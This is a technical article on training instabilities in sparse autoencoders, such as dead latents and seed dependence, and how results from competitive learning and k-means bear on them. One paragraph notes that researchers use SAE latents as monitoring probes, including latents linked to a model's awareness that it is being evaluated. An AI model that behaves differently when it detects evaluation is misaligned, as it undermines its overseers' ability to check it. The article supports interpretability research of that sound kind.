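# Training instabilities in sparse autoencoders and what competitive learning research already knew about them

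## What are sparse autoencoders and competitive learning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It learns to rebuild each snapshot of that activity from a few parts in a long list, and researchers hope that each part will correspond to something a person can recognize. Competitive learning is an older family of methods, dating to the 1970s, in which many units receive the same input and only the best-matching unit learns from it. Engineers use a close relative, vector quantization, to compress speech and images. In all three, many parts or units compete to represent each input, and only a few are used. Users of all three report that some parts or units are never used for any input, and that a second training run can give a different result.

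### Activations and neurons

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, computes with them, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that people can't easily read them as thoughts or words. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use, each layer has 768 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). We can treat these as a vector $x$, a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

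Interpreting $x$ one number, or neuron, at a time often fails. We could label a neuron "blue" if it were high whenever the text said "blue" and near zero otherwise, and if turning it up pushed the model's output towards blue things. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that goes with some concept. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions but for far more that are nearly perpendicular, and if a model uses those, each neuron takes part in many features.

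Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. An SAE does assume that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set. Finding these directions is an old problem called sparse coding. Given many vectors $x$, the task is to find a dictionary $D$ and, for each $x$, a coefficient vector $z$ with few non-zero entries such that $x \approx Dz$. Classical methods usually run a separate search for $z$ on every input, which is too slow for the activations of a large model. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that predicts $z$ in one pass.

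### The equations of a sparse autoencoder

For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and an SAE with $n$ latents, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form as

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of one latent. Its dot product with the shifted input, plus that latent's entry in the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$, gives the latent's pre-activation, a score for how strongly the input points in that latent's direction. The activation rule $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of one latent, and these vectors form the dictionary.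 The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's value in $z$, plus $b_{\text{pre}}$. Much of the literature also calls the latent a "feature", which causes confusion only when the question is whether a latent corresponds to anything real.

An SAE's dictionary normally has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small with 3,072 to 24,576 latents, or 4 to 32 per dimension. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

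Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes codes with too much activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some SAEs omit the penalty because their activation rule already limits the number of active latents. Others add a term to reactivate latents that have stopped activating.

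### Four activation rules

ReLU, the oldest of the rules in current use, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A latent is then active whenever its encoder vector's dot product with the input exceeds $-b_{\text{enc}}$, so the bias acts as a threshold with its sign reversed. ReLU alone does not make a code very sparse, so ReLU SAEs also penalize the sum of the values, $S(z) = \lVert z \rVert_1$, known as L1. Penalizing the number of non-zero entries, written $\lVert z \rVert_0$ or L0, would target sparsity more directly, but this count does not change when a value changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient.

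The L1 penalty makes active latents smaller than they should be, which is called shrinkage. If a single latent is active, its decoder vector has length 1, and its correct value is $a$, then the loss at activation $z$ is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, which is always below the correct value. Halving the encoder weights and doubling the decoder weights also halves the penalty without making the code any sparser. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to prevent this rescaling, which is to hold every decoder vector at length 1.

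TopK removes the penalty. The SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly and the remaining values do not shrink. Gao and colleagues, who took the rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, use no $b_{\text{enc}}$, while Bussmann and colleagues keep one. According to Barez and colleagues, common choices of $k$ range from 32 to 150.

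TopK activates the same number of latents, $k$, for every input. BatchTopK instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from input to input. In the SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, some inputs had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The drawback is that an input's code depends on which other inputs are in its batch, so after training the researchers switch to a single fixed threshold. They estimate it by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of a number of batches.

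JumpReLU gives every latent a threshold of its own, $\theta_i > 0$, and learns it during training:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is the pre-activation. With ReLU, the only way to silence a latent that responds faintly to the wrong inputs is to lower its bias, which also reduces its value on the right ones. A separate threshold screens out the faint responses and leaves the strong ones intact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train with the L0 count itself as the penalty. Since the count and the jump both have zero gradient with respect to $\theta_i$, they use a straight-through estimator, a stand-in gradient that is non-zero only when a pre-activation lands in a narrow window around the threshold. Sparsity pressure reaches the thresholds alone, and the remaining weights learn purely to reconstruct.

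### One input through a toy SAE

In this example, the activations have three numbers and the SAE has four latents, with $k = 2$ and all biases at zero. Each latent uses the same vector to encode and to decode. The input is $x = (3, 0.5, 2)$.

| Latent | Encoder and decoder vector | Pre-activation | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
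| 4 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.9 | 0 |

Latents 1 and 3 have the largest pre-activations, so the reconstruction is $3 \times (1,0,0) + 2 \times (0,0,1) = (3, 0, 2)$. It misses the 0.5 in the middle, so the squared error is 0.25. The next training step adjusts latents 1 and 3 to reduce that error. This input doesn't change latents 2 and 4 because they contributed nothing to the reconstruction.

Latent 4 missed selection by 0.1. An encoder bias of 0.2 would have raised its value to 2.1, above latent 3's, and the reconstruction would have been $(3, 1.26, 1.68)$, with a squared error of 0.68. A small change in one bias can therefore change which latents are selected, and so which ones learn.

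Given the same four scores, ReLU keeps all of them, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps latents 1, 3 and 4. BatchTopK's choice depends on the other inputs in the batch. Suppose the batch also contains the smaller input $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$, whose pre-activations are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.78. BatchTopK then keeps the four largest of the eight scores, which are 3, 2, 1.9 and 0.9, so the first input gets three latents and the second gets one.

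### Competitive learning

A competitive learning network has a fixed number of units, each with a weight vector $w_i$ of the same length as the input. On each input the network finds the unit whose weight vector lies nearest, which is the winner, and sets its output to 1 and all other outputs to 0. Mozer, in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning*, writes the conventional update as

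$$\Delta w_i = \epsilon\, y_i\,(x - w_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the unit's output and $\epsilon$ is a step size between 0 and 1. For every loser $y_i = 0$ and nothing happens. The winner moves a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way to the input. With units at $(0,0)$, $(4,2)$ and $(10,10)$, an input at $(3,1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second unit wins and moves to $(3.9, 1.9)$.

*On-line Update* (Fritzke, 1997) describes a procedure that places the units at randomly drawn inputs, then repeatedly draws an input, finds the winning unit and moves it towards that input. Over many inputs, each unit drifts towards the middle of the inputs it wins. If the learning rate $\epsilon$ is constant, the unit keeps jittering around that middle. If $\epsilon$ is instead $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the unit has won so far, its weight vector is exactly the average of all the inputs it has won.

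In basic competitive learning, one unit wins for each input, and the network's output is only which unit was nearest. An SAE can use several latents for the same input and scale each one's contribution up or down.

### Vector quantization and k-means

Vector quantization starts from a practical need: to send or store a vector cheaply. Sender and receiver share a codebook, a finite list of code vectors $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The sender finds the code vector nearest to the input and transmits only its number, and the receiver looks the number up. With 1,024 code vectors this costs 10 bits per input, whatever the length of the vector. The price is distortion, the difference between the input and the code vector that replaces it. Designers can measure it in many ways. The most common choice is the squared distance, whose average over the data is

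$$D = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \lVert x - c_i \rVert_2^2\Big].$$

Linde, Buzo and Gray (1980), in *An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design*, gave the field its standard method for choosing the codebook. The algorithm alternates two steps. It assigns each input to the nearest code vector, then replaces each code vector with the best one for its group, which under squared distance is the group's mean. Neither step can increase the distortion, and the algorithm stops once the relative improvement falls below a preset level. Linde and colleagues traced the idea to an unpublished Bell Laboratories paper that Lloyd wrote in 1957, and noted that others had since rediscovered versions of it several times. They used their version to reduce the rate of a speech system from 6,000 to 1,400 bits per second, with only a slight loss of quality as judged by untrained listeners.

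Most people now call this loop k-means when it uses squared distance. It is the standard method for sorting data into clusters. Some texts use the name only for the version that processes one input at a time with a shrinking step size. The $k$ in k-means is the size of the codebook and is unrelated to the $k$ in TopK.

Competitive learning reduces the same distortion by smaller steps. Mozer, following Durbin, considers a softer form of competition whose error over the inputs $x_p$ is

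$$E = -T \sum_p \ln \sum_i e^{-\lVert w_i - x_p \rVert^2 / T}.$$

As $T$ shrinks towards zero, the nearest unit dominates the inner sum, and $E$ becomes the sum over all inputs of the squared distance to the nearest unit, which is the total distortion of a codebook made of the weight vectors. For each input, the gradient is parallel to $x - w_i$ for the winner and zero for every other unit, so gradient descent gives the update rule above.

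### Dead latents and seeds

A latent is dead if it is never active on the data over some stated window, and a unit is dead if it never wins. In the example with three units, if every input falls in the square between $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, the unit at $(10,10)$ is dead from the start because one of the other two is always nearer.

The length of the window matters because a latent for a rare subject may not activate for a long time and still be useful. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues suggest using a rate instead, such as activity on fewer than 0.01% of inputs, and advise adapting the cutoff to the case. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable. Gao and colleagues found that, by their own definition, up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the latents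 in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, which is still more than a million.

A seed is a number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and often the order of the data. Two runs with the same data, settings and seed should give the same result, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Changing only the seed shows how much the result depends on chance.

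K-means gives a simple example of how the starting code vectors can affect the result. Suppose there are four data points at the corners of a rectangle, $(-1,-0.5)$, $(-1,0.5)$, $(1,-0.5)$ and $(1,0.5)$, and two code vectors. If the code vectors start near the left and right sides, they settle at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, with a mean squared distortion of 0.25. If they start near the top and bottom, they settle at $(0,0.5)$ and $(0,-0.5)$, with a distortion of 1. Further iterations change neither result, because every point is already with its nearest code vector and every code vector is already at the mean of its points. The second result is a local minimum with four times the distortion of the first. *Vector quantization*, an IEEE overview, gives this as the reason the choice of starting codebook is important.

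### What people use SAEs for

This matters in practice because researchers use SAE latents to monitor models. *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, identify the important latents active in them, and use these as probes to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behavior arises. Some of the latents relate to distress or to the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. A dead latent can't flag anything, and one that appears under one training seed but not another is weak support for a claim about the model. A plausible label doesn't establish that a latent reflects something the model learned, either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which automatic labeling produced plausible descriptions for SAEs trained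 on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

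## How closely do the two methods correspond?

An SAE is a competitive learning network if it activates one latent per input ($k = 1$), each latent uses the same vector $w_i$ to encode and decode (tied weights), and the active latent always has the value 1. Few SAEs in use meet any of these conditions, so how useful the older results are depends on what changes when each condition is dropped.

### From the largest score to the nearest unit

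If the winner's value is 1, the reconstruction is simply $w_i$, and the error is

$$\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\left(w_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2\right).$$

Because $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, the latent with the largest $w_i \cdot x - \lVert w_i \rVert^2/2$ is the one whose vector is nearest to the input. This score is an ordinary SAE pre-activation with $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$ and an encoder bias of $-\lVert w_i \rVert^2/2$.

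The learning rule comes from the same error. Its gradient with respect to the winner's vector is $-2(x - w_i)$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\Delta w_i = 2\eta\,(x - w_i),$$

which is the competitive learning update with $\epsilon = 2\eta$. The losers don't appear in the error, so they stay where they are.

The bias can change which unit wins. Take the input $(1, 0.2)$ and units at $(1,0)$ and $(3,3)$. The dot products are 1 and 3.6, so without a bias the second unit wins, although its squared distance from the input is 11.84 and the first unit's is 0.04. Subtracting half of each unit's squared length changes the scores to 0.5 and $-5.4$, so the nearer unit wins. Mozer objected to a rival model that compared raw dot products because it was hard to tell what the winner had captured or whether the input could be reconstructed from it. Holding every vector at length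 1 would also solve the problem, because the subtracted term would then be equal for all units. SAEs usually do this to their decoder vectors, but the encoder vectors determine which unit wins, and their lengths are normally unconstrained.

### When the active value is free

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) describes clustering as an extreme kind of sparse representation, in which each input uses one dictionary vector with a coefficient of exactly one. Letting the coefficient vary gives gain-shape vector quantization, which treats a vector's length (gain) separately from its direction (shape). *Dictionary Learning for Robotic Grasp Recognition and Detection* (2016) describes doing this by choosing the dictionary vector with the largest absolute dot product with the input and using that dot product as the coefficient. Allowing several vectors per input gives sparse coding in general.

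*Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Schnass, 2014) works through the algebra for cases with one active vector. If the vector $w$ has length 1, the best coefficient for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$, which leaves a squared error of $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (w \cdot x)^2$.

| Allowed value | Length of vectors | Winner | Best vector for the inputs it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | smallest distance | their mean |
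| 1 or −1 | 1 | largest absolute dot product | their mean after matching signs, rescaled to length 1 |
| any number | 1 | largest squared dot product | their largest singular vector |

The largest singular vector is the direction along which the inputs have the greatest total squared projection, so a unit whose value is free to vary represents a direction rather than a point. For example, if one unit must represent the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(10,10)$, k-means places it at $(5.5, 5.5)$, with a squared error of 40.5 on each. An SAE latent pointing along the diagonal reconstructs both exactly, with values of about 1.4 and 14.1. SAEs usually allow only positive values, so $(-1,-1)$ would need a second latent.

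Longer inputs also have more influence in a sparse autoencoder. With tied weights of length 1 and the value $a = w \cdot x$, the gradient step is $2\eta\,a\,(x - a w)$. This step turns $w$ towards the input, and its size is proportional to the input's squared length. Doubling an input's length without changing its direction therefore makes the step four times as large. In competitive learning, the size of the step depends only on the distance between the unit and the input.

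The extra freedom may make the true features harder to find. Schnass considers data generated from a known dictionary. She reports that minimizing the squared error with one free coefficient can recover the dictionary to arbitrary precision only if it is tight, meaning roughly that its vectors cover all directions evenly. She conjectures that the same holds with more coefficients. SAEs minimize the same error with a more restricted encoder. If the result also applies to them, an SAE could learn slightly wrong directions even with unlimited data and perfect training.

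### Biases and power diagrams

A contest between units divides the input space into cells, one for each possible winner. If the nearest unit wins, the border between two cells lies halfway between their units, and the division is a Voronoi diagram. A power diagram adjusts the contest with a weight $\alpha_i$ for each unit. As *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines it, the winner is the unit with the smallest

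$$\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the unit's position. Adding the same constant to every weight changes nothing. Raising one unit's weight pushes its borders outwards without bending or tilting them. DeSieno's conscience rule of 1988, which makes it easier for units that rarely win to do so, adds a bias of this kind to each distance.

If two units sit at 0 and 4 on a line, the border between them is at $2 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)/8$. If the first unit's weight is larger by 8, the border moves from 2 to 3. If it is larger by 24, the border moves to 5, and even an input at the second unit's own position is assigned to the first. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) notes that in power diagrams in general, a cell's center can lie outside the cell because of the weights.

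If we add a third unit at 8, with the same weight as the first, and lower the middle unit's weight by $h$, the middle unit's cell runs from $2 + h/8$ to $6 - h/8$ and disappears when $h$ reaches 16. Biases can therefore make a unit dead for every possible input. Without biases, this can't happen to a unit that has a position of its own, because it wins at least for inputs at that position. It can be dead only if no data fall in its cell.

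An SAE's encoder produces the same geometry, since completing the square gives

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i\right), \qquad \alpha_i = 2b_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2.$$

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami et al., 2025) proves that this extends to any $k$. Each cell then corresponds to a set of $k$ latents and contains the inputs for which all of them score higher than every other latent. These cells form a $k$th-order power diagram, and every such diagram has a TopK encoder that produces it. Each cell is also a cell of an ordinary power diagram, where its center is the average of its $k$ latents' encoder vectors.

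With four latents and $k = 2$, as in the toy SAE above, there are six possible pairs and so six centers, but only four vectors determine them. Some arrangements of centers are therefore impossible. Budd and colleagues give the example of a regular hexagon, whose six corners can't be the pairwise averages of any four points. Changing one encoder vector moves three of the six centers, whereas changing one code vector in a codebook moves only one. With 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, there are about $10^{76}$ possible sets of 32 latents, and almost none of them occur in any dataset.

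A conscience bias in competitive learning affects only which unit wins, but an SAE's bias also changes the active latent's value. If a single latent is active, with tied weights of length 1, the value that best reconstructs the input is $w \cdot x$, but the SAE uses $w \cdot x + b$. A bias large enough to activate a latent that would otherwise lose therefore makes its reconstruction worse.

Budd and colleagues use the same geometry to compare reconstructions. If the encoder outputs only which cell an input is in, and the decoder returns the mean of that cell, the loss is exactly the k-means objective. They describe SAEs as a generalization of this "k-means autoencoder" in which there can be more cells than latents and the reconstruction can vary linearly with the input within a cell.

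The most accurate autoencoder of this general form would give each cell its own mean and its own principal components, the directions in which the data in that cell vary most. An SAE is less accurate because it uses the same decoder vectors in many cells, but sharing them also allows a latent to mean the same thing in each cell. On 100 points from three clusters in a plane, TopK SAEs consistently had lower error than k-means and higher error than k-means with one principal component added per cluster. The theoretical comparison leaves out the sharing of decoder vectors, so we can't infer from it how close to the optimum an SAE could get while still sharing them.

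### Which concepts each activation rule can pick out

A cell shows which set of latents is active, but whether one latent can match one concept depends on the latent's receptive field, the set of all inputs that activate it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the receptive fields for three activation rules.

With ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score, so its receptive field is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. With TopK and no encoder bias, the receptive field is a union of wedges that meet at $b_{\text{pre}}$. This is the power diagram with every $b_i = 0$, and it suits concepts that differ in direction. With BatchTopK, a fixed threshold replaces the competition after training, so the receptive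 fields become half-spaces too.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced at equal angles around the origin, with distances alternating between 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains part of an outer one. The researchers scored latents by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on all of a cluster's points and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK latents did rather poorly on both, although the best one captured the outer cluster fairly well.

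Reconstruction error didn't reveal the problem. With many active latents, TopK SAEs had the lowest error because they used two latents as a pair of axes for the whole plane. In a shorter account, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), the same researchers argue that plots of error against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAEs, are not enough to judge how well an SAE extracts concepts.

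A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters varying internally along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster, while the other rules adapted to some extent. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension.

The researchers' own design, SpaDE, goes back to measuring distance, scoring each latent by the squared distance from the input to a learned prototype. It lets the number of active latents vary. On the two-dimensional data, it scored 1 on both kinds of cluster and had far fewer dead latents than the other SAEs at every level of sparsity. These data suit SpaDE, though, because they consist of separate clusters with one concept per input, whereas the superposition hypothesis is that activations are sums of several features. Hindupur and colleagues also tested SAEs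 with 200 latents on activations from DINOv2, an image model, using pictures from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents were the most specific there too, with an F1 of 1 for a few classes. The experiments make a good case that the activation rule affects which concepts an SAE finds, but they are weaker evidence that choosing latents by distance would be better for a large language model.

### Where the correspondence breaks

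The analogy with competitive learning is loose for ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, because a latent can be active without outscoring any other. Their latents compete only during training, by reducing the error left for others to explain. The explanation that a unit dies because a nearer unit wins every input applies much more directly to TopK.

Even in TopK, several winners share one reconstruction. Each active latent's decoder vector $d_i$ changes by

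$$\Delta d_i = 2\eta\, z_i\,(x - \hat{x}),$$

so it moves towards whatever the whole group missed. In the toy SAE, the reconstruction missed only the input's middle number, so latents 1 and 3 both move towards $(0,1,0)$, which neither represented before. In competitive learning each would have moved towards the input itself.

This puts in doubt the result that a unit ends up at the mean of the inputs it wins, which Mozer uses as a property of any optimal solution. An SAE's best decoder vectors are the joint solution of a regression, so each depends on the others. Mozer's network also had several winners per input, but it chose them one after another from separate pools and subtracted each winner's vector before choosing the next, so the result still held at every stage. TopK instead chooses all its winners at once from the original input.

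Results for a single winner can fail when inputs contain several features. Schnass gives an example in which every input is an equal mixture of two perpendicular dictionary vectors, with random signs. If training maximizes only each input's largest absolute dot product with a dictionary vector, tilting one vector slightly towards another improves the score. The tilted vector has a larger dot product with some mixtures of the two, and on every other input some untilted vector still gives as large a dot product as before, so the true dictionary is not a local optimum.

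An SAE's encoder can also select a latent that doesn't give the smallest reconstruction error. In the toy example, a small encoder bias was enough to cause this. Competitive learning always selects the unit with the smallest error because it uses the same vector to select a unit and to reconstruct the input. Hindupur and colleagues started their decoders as copies of the encoders and then let the two change freely. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exception, a TopK SAE that keeps the weights tied to make training more stable and features more coherent.

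Separate encoder and decoder weights weaken the argument that winning reinforces itself. A competitive learning unit always moves towards an input it wins, which makes it more likely to win that input again. In a sparse autoencoder with $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$, an active latent's encoder vector changes by $2\eta\,\big(d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\,x$. If the reconstruction overshoots along the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, the dot product is negative and the encoder vector moves away from the input.

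Linde and colleagues' guarantee that the error never rises from one step to the next is also in doubt, because it requires that each input go to its best code vector. Budd and colleagues tried a similar alternation for SAEs, improving the encoder by gradient descent and then solving exactly for the best decoder. On images of handwritten digits, this beat ordinary training, especially with little data. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, it did better with ReLU but became unstable with TopK at small $k$. Even at $k = 320$ and $k = 640$, well above the usual range, it did worse than ordinary training. Their convergence theorem assumes that the encoder is also solved exactly, which gradient descent doesn't do.

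The optimizer is another difference. SAE researchers commonly train with Adam, which bases each step on a running average of past gradients. With the momentum of 0.9 that Hindupur and colleagues used, a latent that stops being active keeps moving. Its first idle step is about 90% as large as its last active one, and the steps take about 22 more updates to shrink to a tenth of that size. A newly dead latent therefore doesn't stop where it last won, whereas the old theory assumes that losers stay exactly still. Adam also divides each step by a running measure of gradient size, so a latent with weak gradients can move as far as one with strong gradients. This scaling prevents the exact averages that Fritzke's procedure gives when the learning rate is one over the number of wins.

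SAE researchers normally train on activations from a finished model, so the input data are fixed. In this respect an SAE is closer to k-means than to the codebook of a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that learns its encoder and codebook together. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) describes learning that codebook as a k-means problem that is solved while the encoder changes and is known to leave many codes unused. Explanations in which the inputs move away from a code therefore don't apply directly to SAEs. The one exception is $b_{\text{pre}}$, which the SAE learns during training and subtracts from every activation, so changing it shifts all the inputs together relative to the encoder vectors.

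## Why do some latents and units never become active?

In competitive learning, only the winning unit updates its weights, so a unit that never wins never changes. DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, credits Rumelhart and Zipser with noticing in 1985 that this can leave some units permanently inactive. They encountered the problem while training a network on letters drawn on a 7-by-14 grid. Many of the grid points were blank in every letter, and a unit could start with most of its weight on those points. Other units then scored higher on every letter, so it never won. Rumelhart and Zipser pictured the inputs as a tight cluster of points on a sphere, with one weight vector close to the cluster and another too far away ever to win.

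### Starting positions in competitive learning

DeSieno simulated a simple case in which the inputs were single numbers between 0 and 1, each the product of two random numbers, so most of them were near 0. All 15 units started at 0.5. In two runs of ordinary competitive learning, one with 3,200 inputs and one with 9,600, several units never won an input. In another run, DeSieno left a gap in the data between 0.2 and 0.4. Only one unit crossed the gap, and from then on it won every input below 0.2. If DeSieno made the gap by discarding inputs, that unit had to represent about 69% of the data.

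Rumelhart and Zipser's remedies act during training, either by letting losing units learn a little or by making them easier to activate. Other researchers changed how units are initialized. The simplest method, used in Fritzke's procedure, starts each unit at a randomly chosen input, so that it can win at least that input unless another unit shares its position.

Hecht-Nielsen's method of 1987 moved the inputs instead. As DeSieno describes it, the network sees a mixture of each input $x$ and a fixed vector $u$ whose entries are all equal, which we can write as

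$$(1-\beta)\,u + \beta\,x.$$

When $\beta$ is small, all the inputs lie close to $u$, and units that start near $u$ have data all around them. As $\beta$ rises to 1, the inputs spread out to their true positions and pull the units along.

Barez and colleagues list three causes of dead latents in SAEs. Initial weights may point to regions with little data, a strong sparsity penalty may silence latents early in training, or a few latents may capture the common patterns first and leave the others with nothing useful to add. Recent work suggests that initial weights matter more than most SAE researchers had assumed.

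### The constant part of a pre-activation

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) examines why the same SAE with the same settings left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72% dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The rate also varied within ESM3, a protein language model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the SAEs were identical, the cause had to lie in the activations.

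In the layers with many dead latents, a few of the numbers in the activation were large and nearly the same for every input. The mean activation $\mu$ was therefore long compared with the variation around it. If all biases are zero, as they are at the start of training, a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

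The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains. Suppose one number in the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent whose encoder vector has a weight of 0.01 on the large number gets a shift of 10, and one with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10. The encoder vector has length 1, so the signal has a standard deviation of about 1 and is almost never large enough to cancel the shift. A tiny random difference in one weight therefore determines whether the latent is active on almost every input or almost none.

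A latent can be dead at the start in two ways. Simon and colleagues call it dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no input brings its pre-activation above zero. They call it dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest, because latents with larger shifts fill all $k$ places on every input.

### Predicting the death rate from one ratio

How many latents die in each way depends mainly on the ratio

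$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{s},$$

where $s$ is the root-mean-square distance of the activations from their mean. To see why, let each encoder vector start as a random direction of length 1 in a space of $d$ dimensions. Its dot product with any fixed vector $v$ is then approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v \rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. For a typical latent, the signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{d}$.

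Now test each latent on $N$ inputs. If the signal is also normal, its largest value over those inputs is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For $N = 100{,}000$, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is below $-C s/\sqrt{d}$, because even its best input can't lift it above zero. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and gives

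$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For TopK the latent has to clear a higher bar than zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same $k$ latents win on every input. The bar is then the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above average. The same argument gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

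Suppose an SAE has $n = 8192$ latents, $k = 64$ and $\gamma = 8$. Then $C/\gamma$ is 0.53 and $\Phi(-0.53)$ is about 0.30, so about 30% of the latents are dead by ReLU. The threshold $t_k$ is 2.42, and $\Phi(2.42 - 0.53)$ is about 0.97, so about 97% of the latents never reach the top 64. That 97% includes the 30% dead by ReLU, and only about 240 of the 8,192 latents are ever active.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
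|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 61% |
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The first column of percentages levels off at 50% because a random direction is as likely to point along the mean as against it. The second levels off at $1 - k/n$ because the same $k = 64$ latents then win on every input.

The TopK formula is least accurate when $\gamma$ is small, because the bar then depends on the signals as well as the shifts. On any one input, the pre-activations of all the latents have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2}/\sqrt{d}$, so the true bar is higher than the formula's by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$. It is 41% higher at $\gamma = 1$, 5% at $\gamma = 3$ and under 1% at $\gamma = 8$. The formula therefore predicts too few deaths at low $\gamma$, and the 61% in the table is probably too low. In Simon and colleagues'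 experiments on artificial data, the formula became accurate above $\gamma = 3$.

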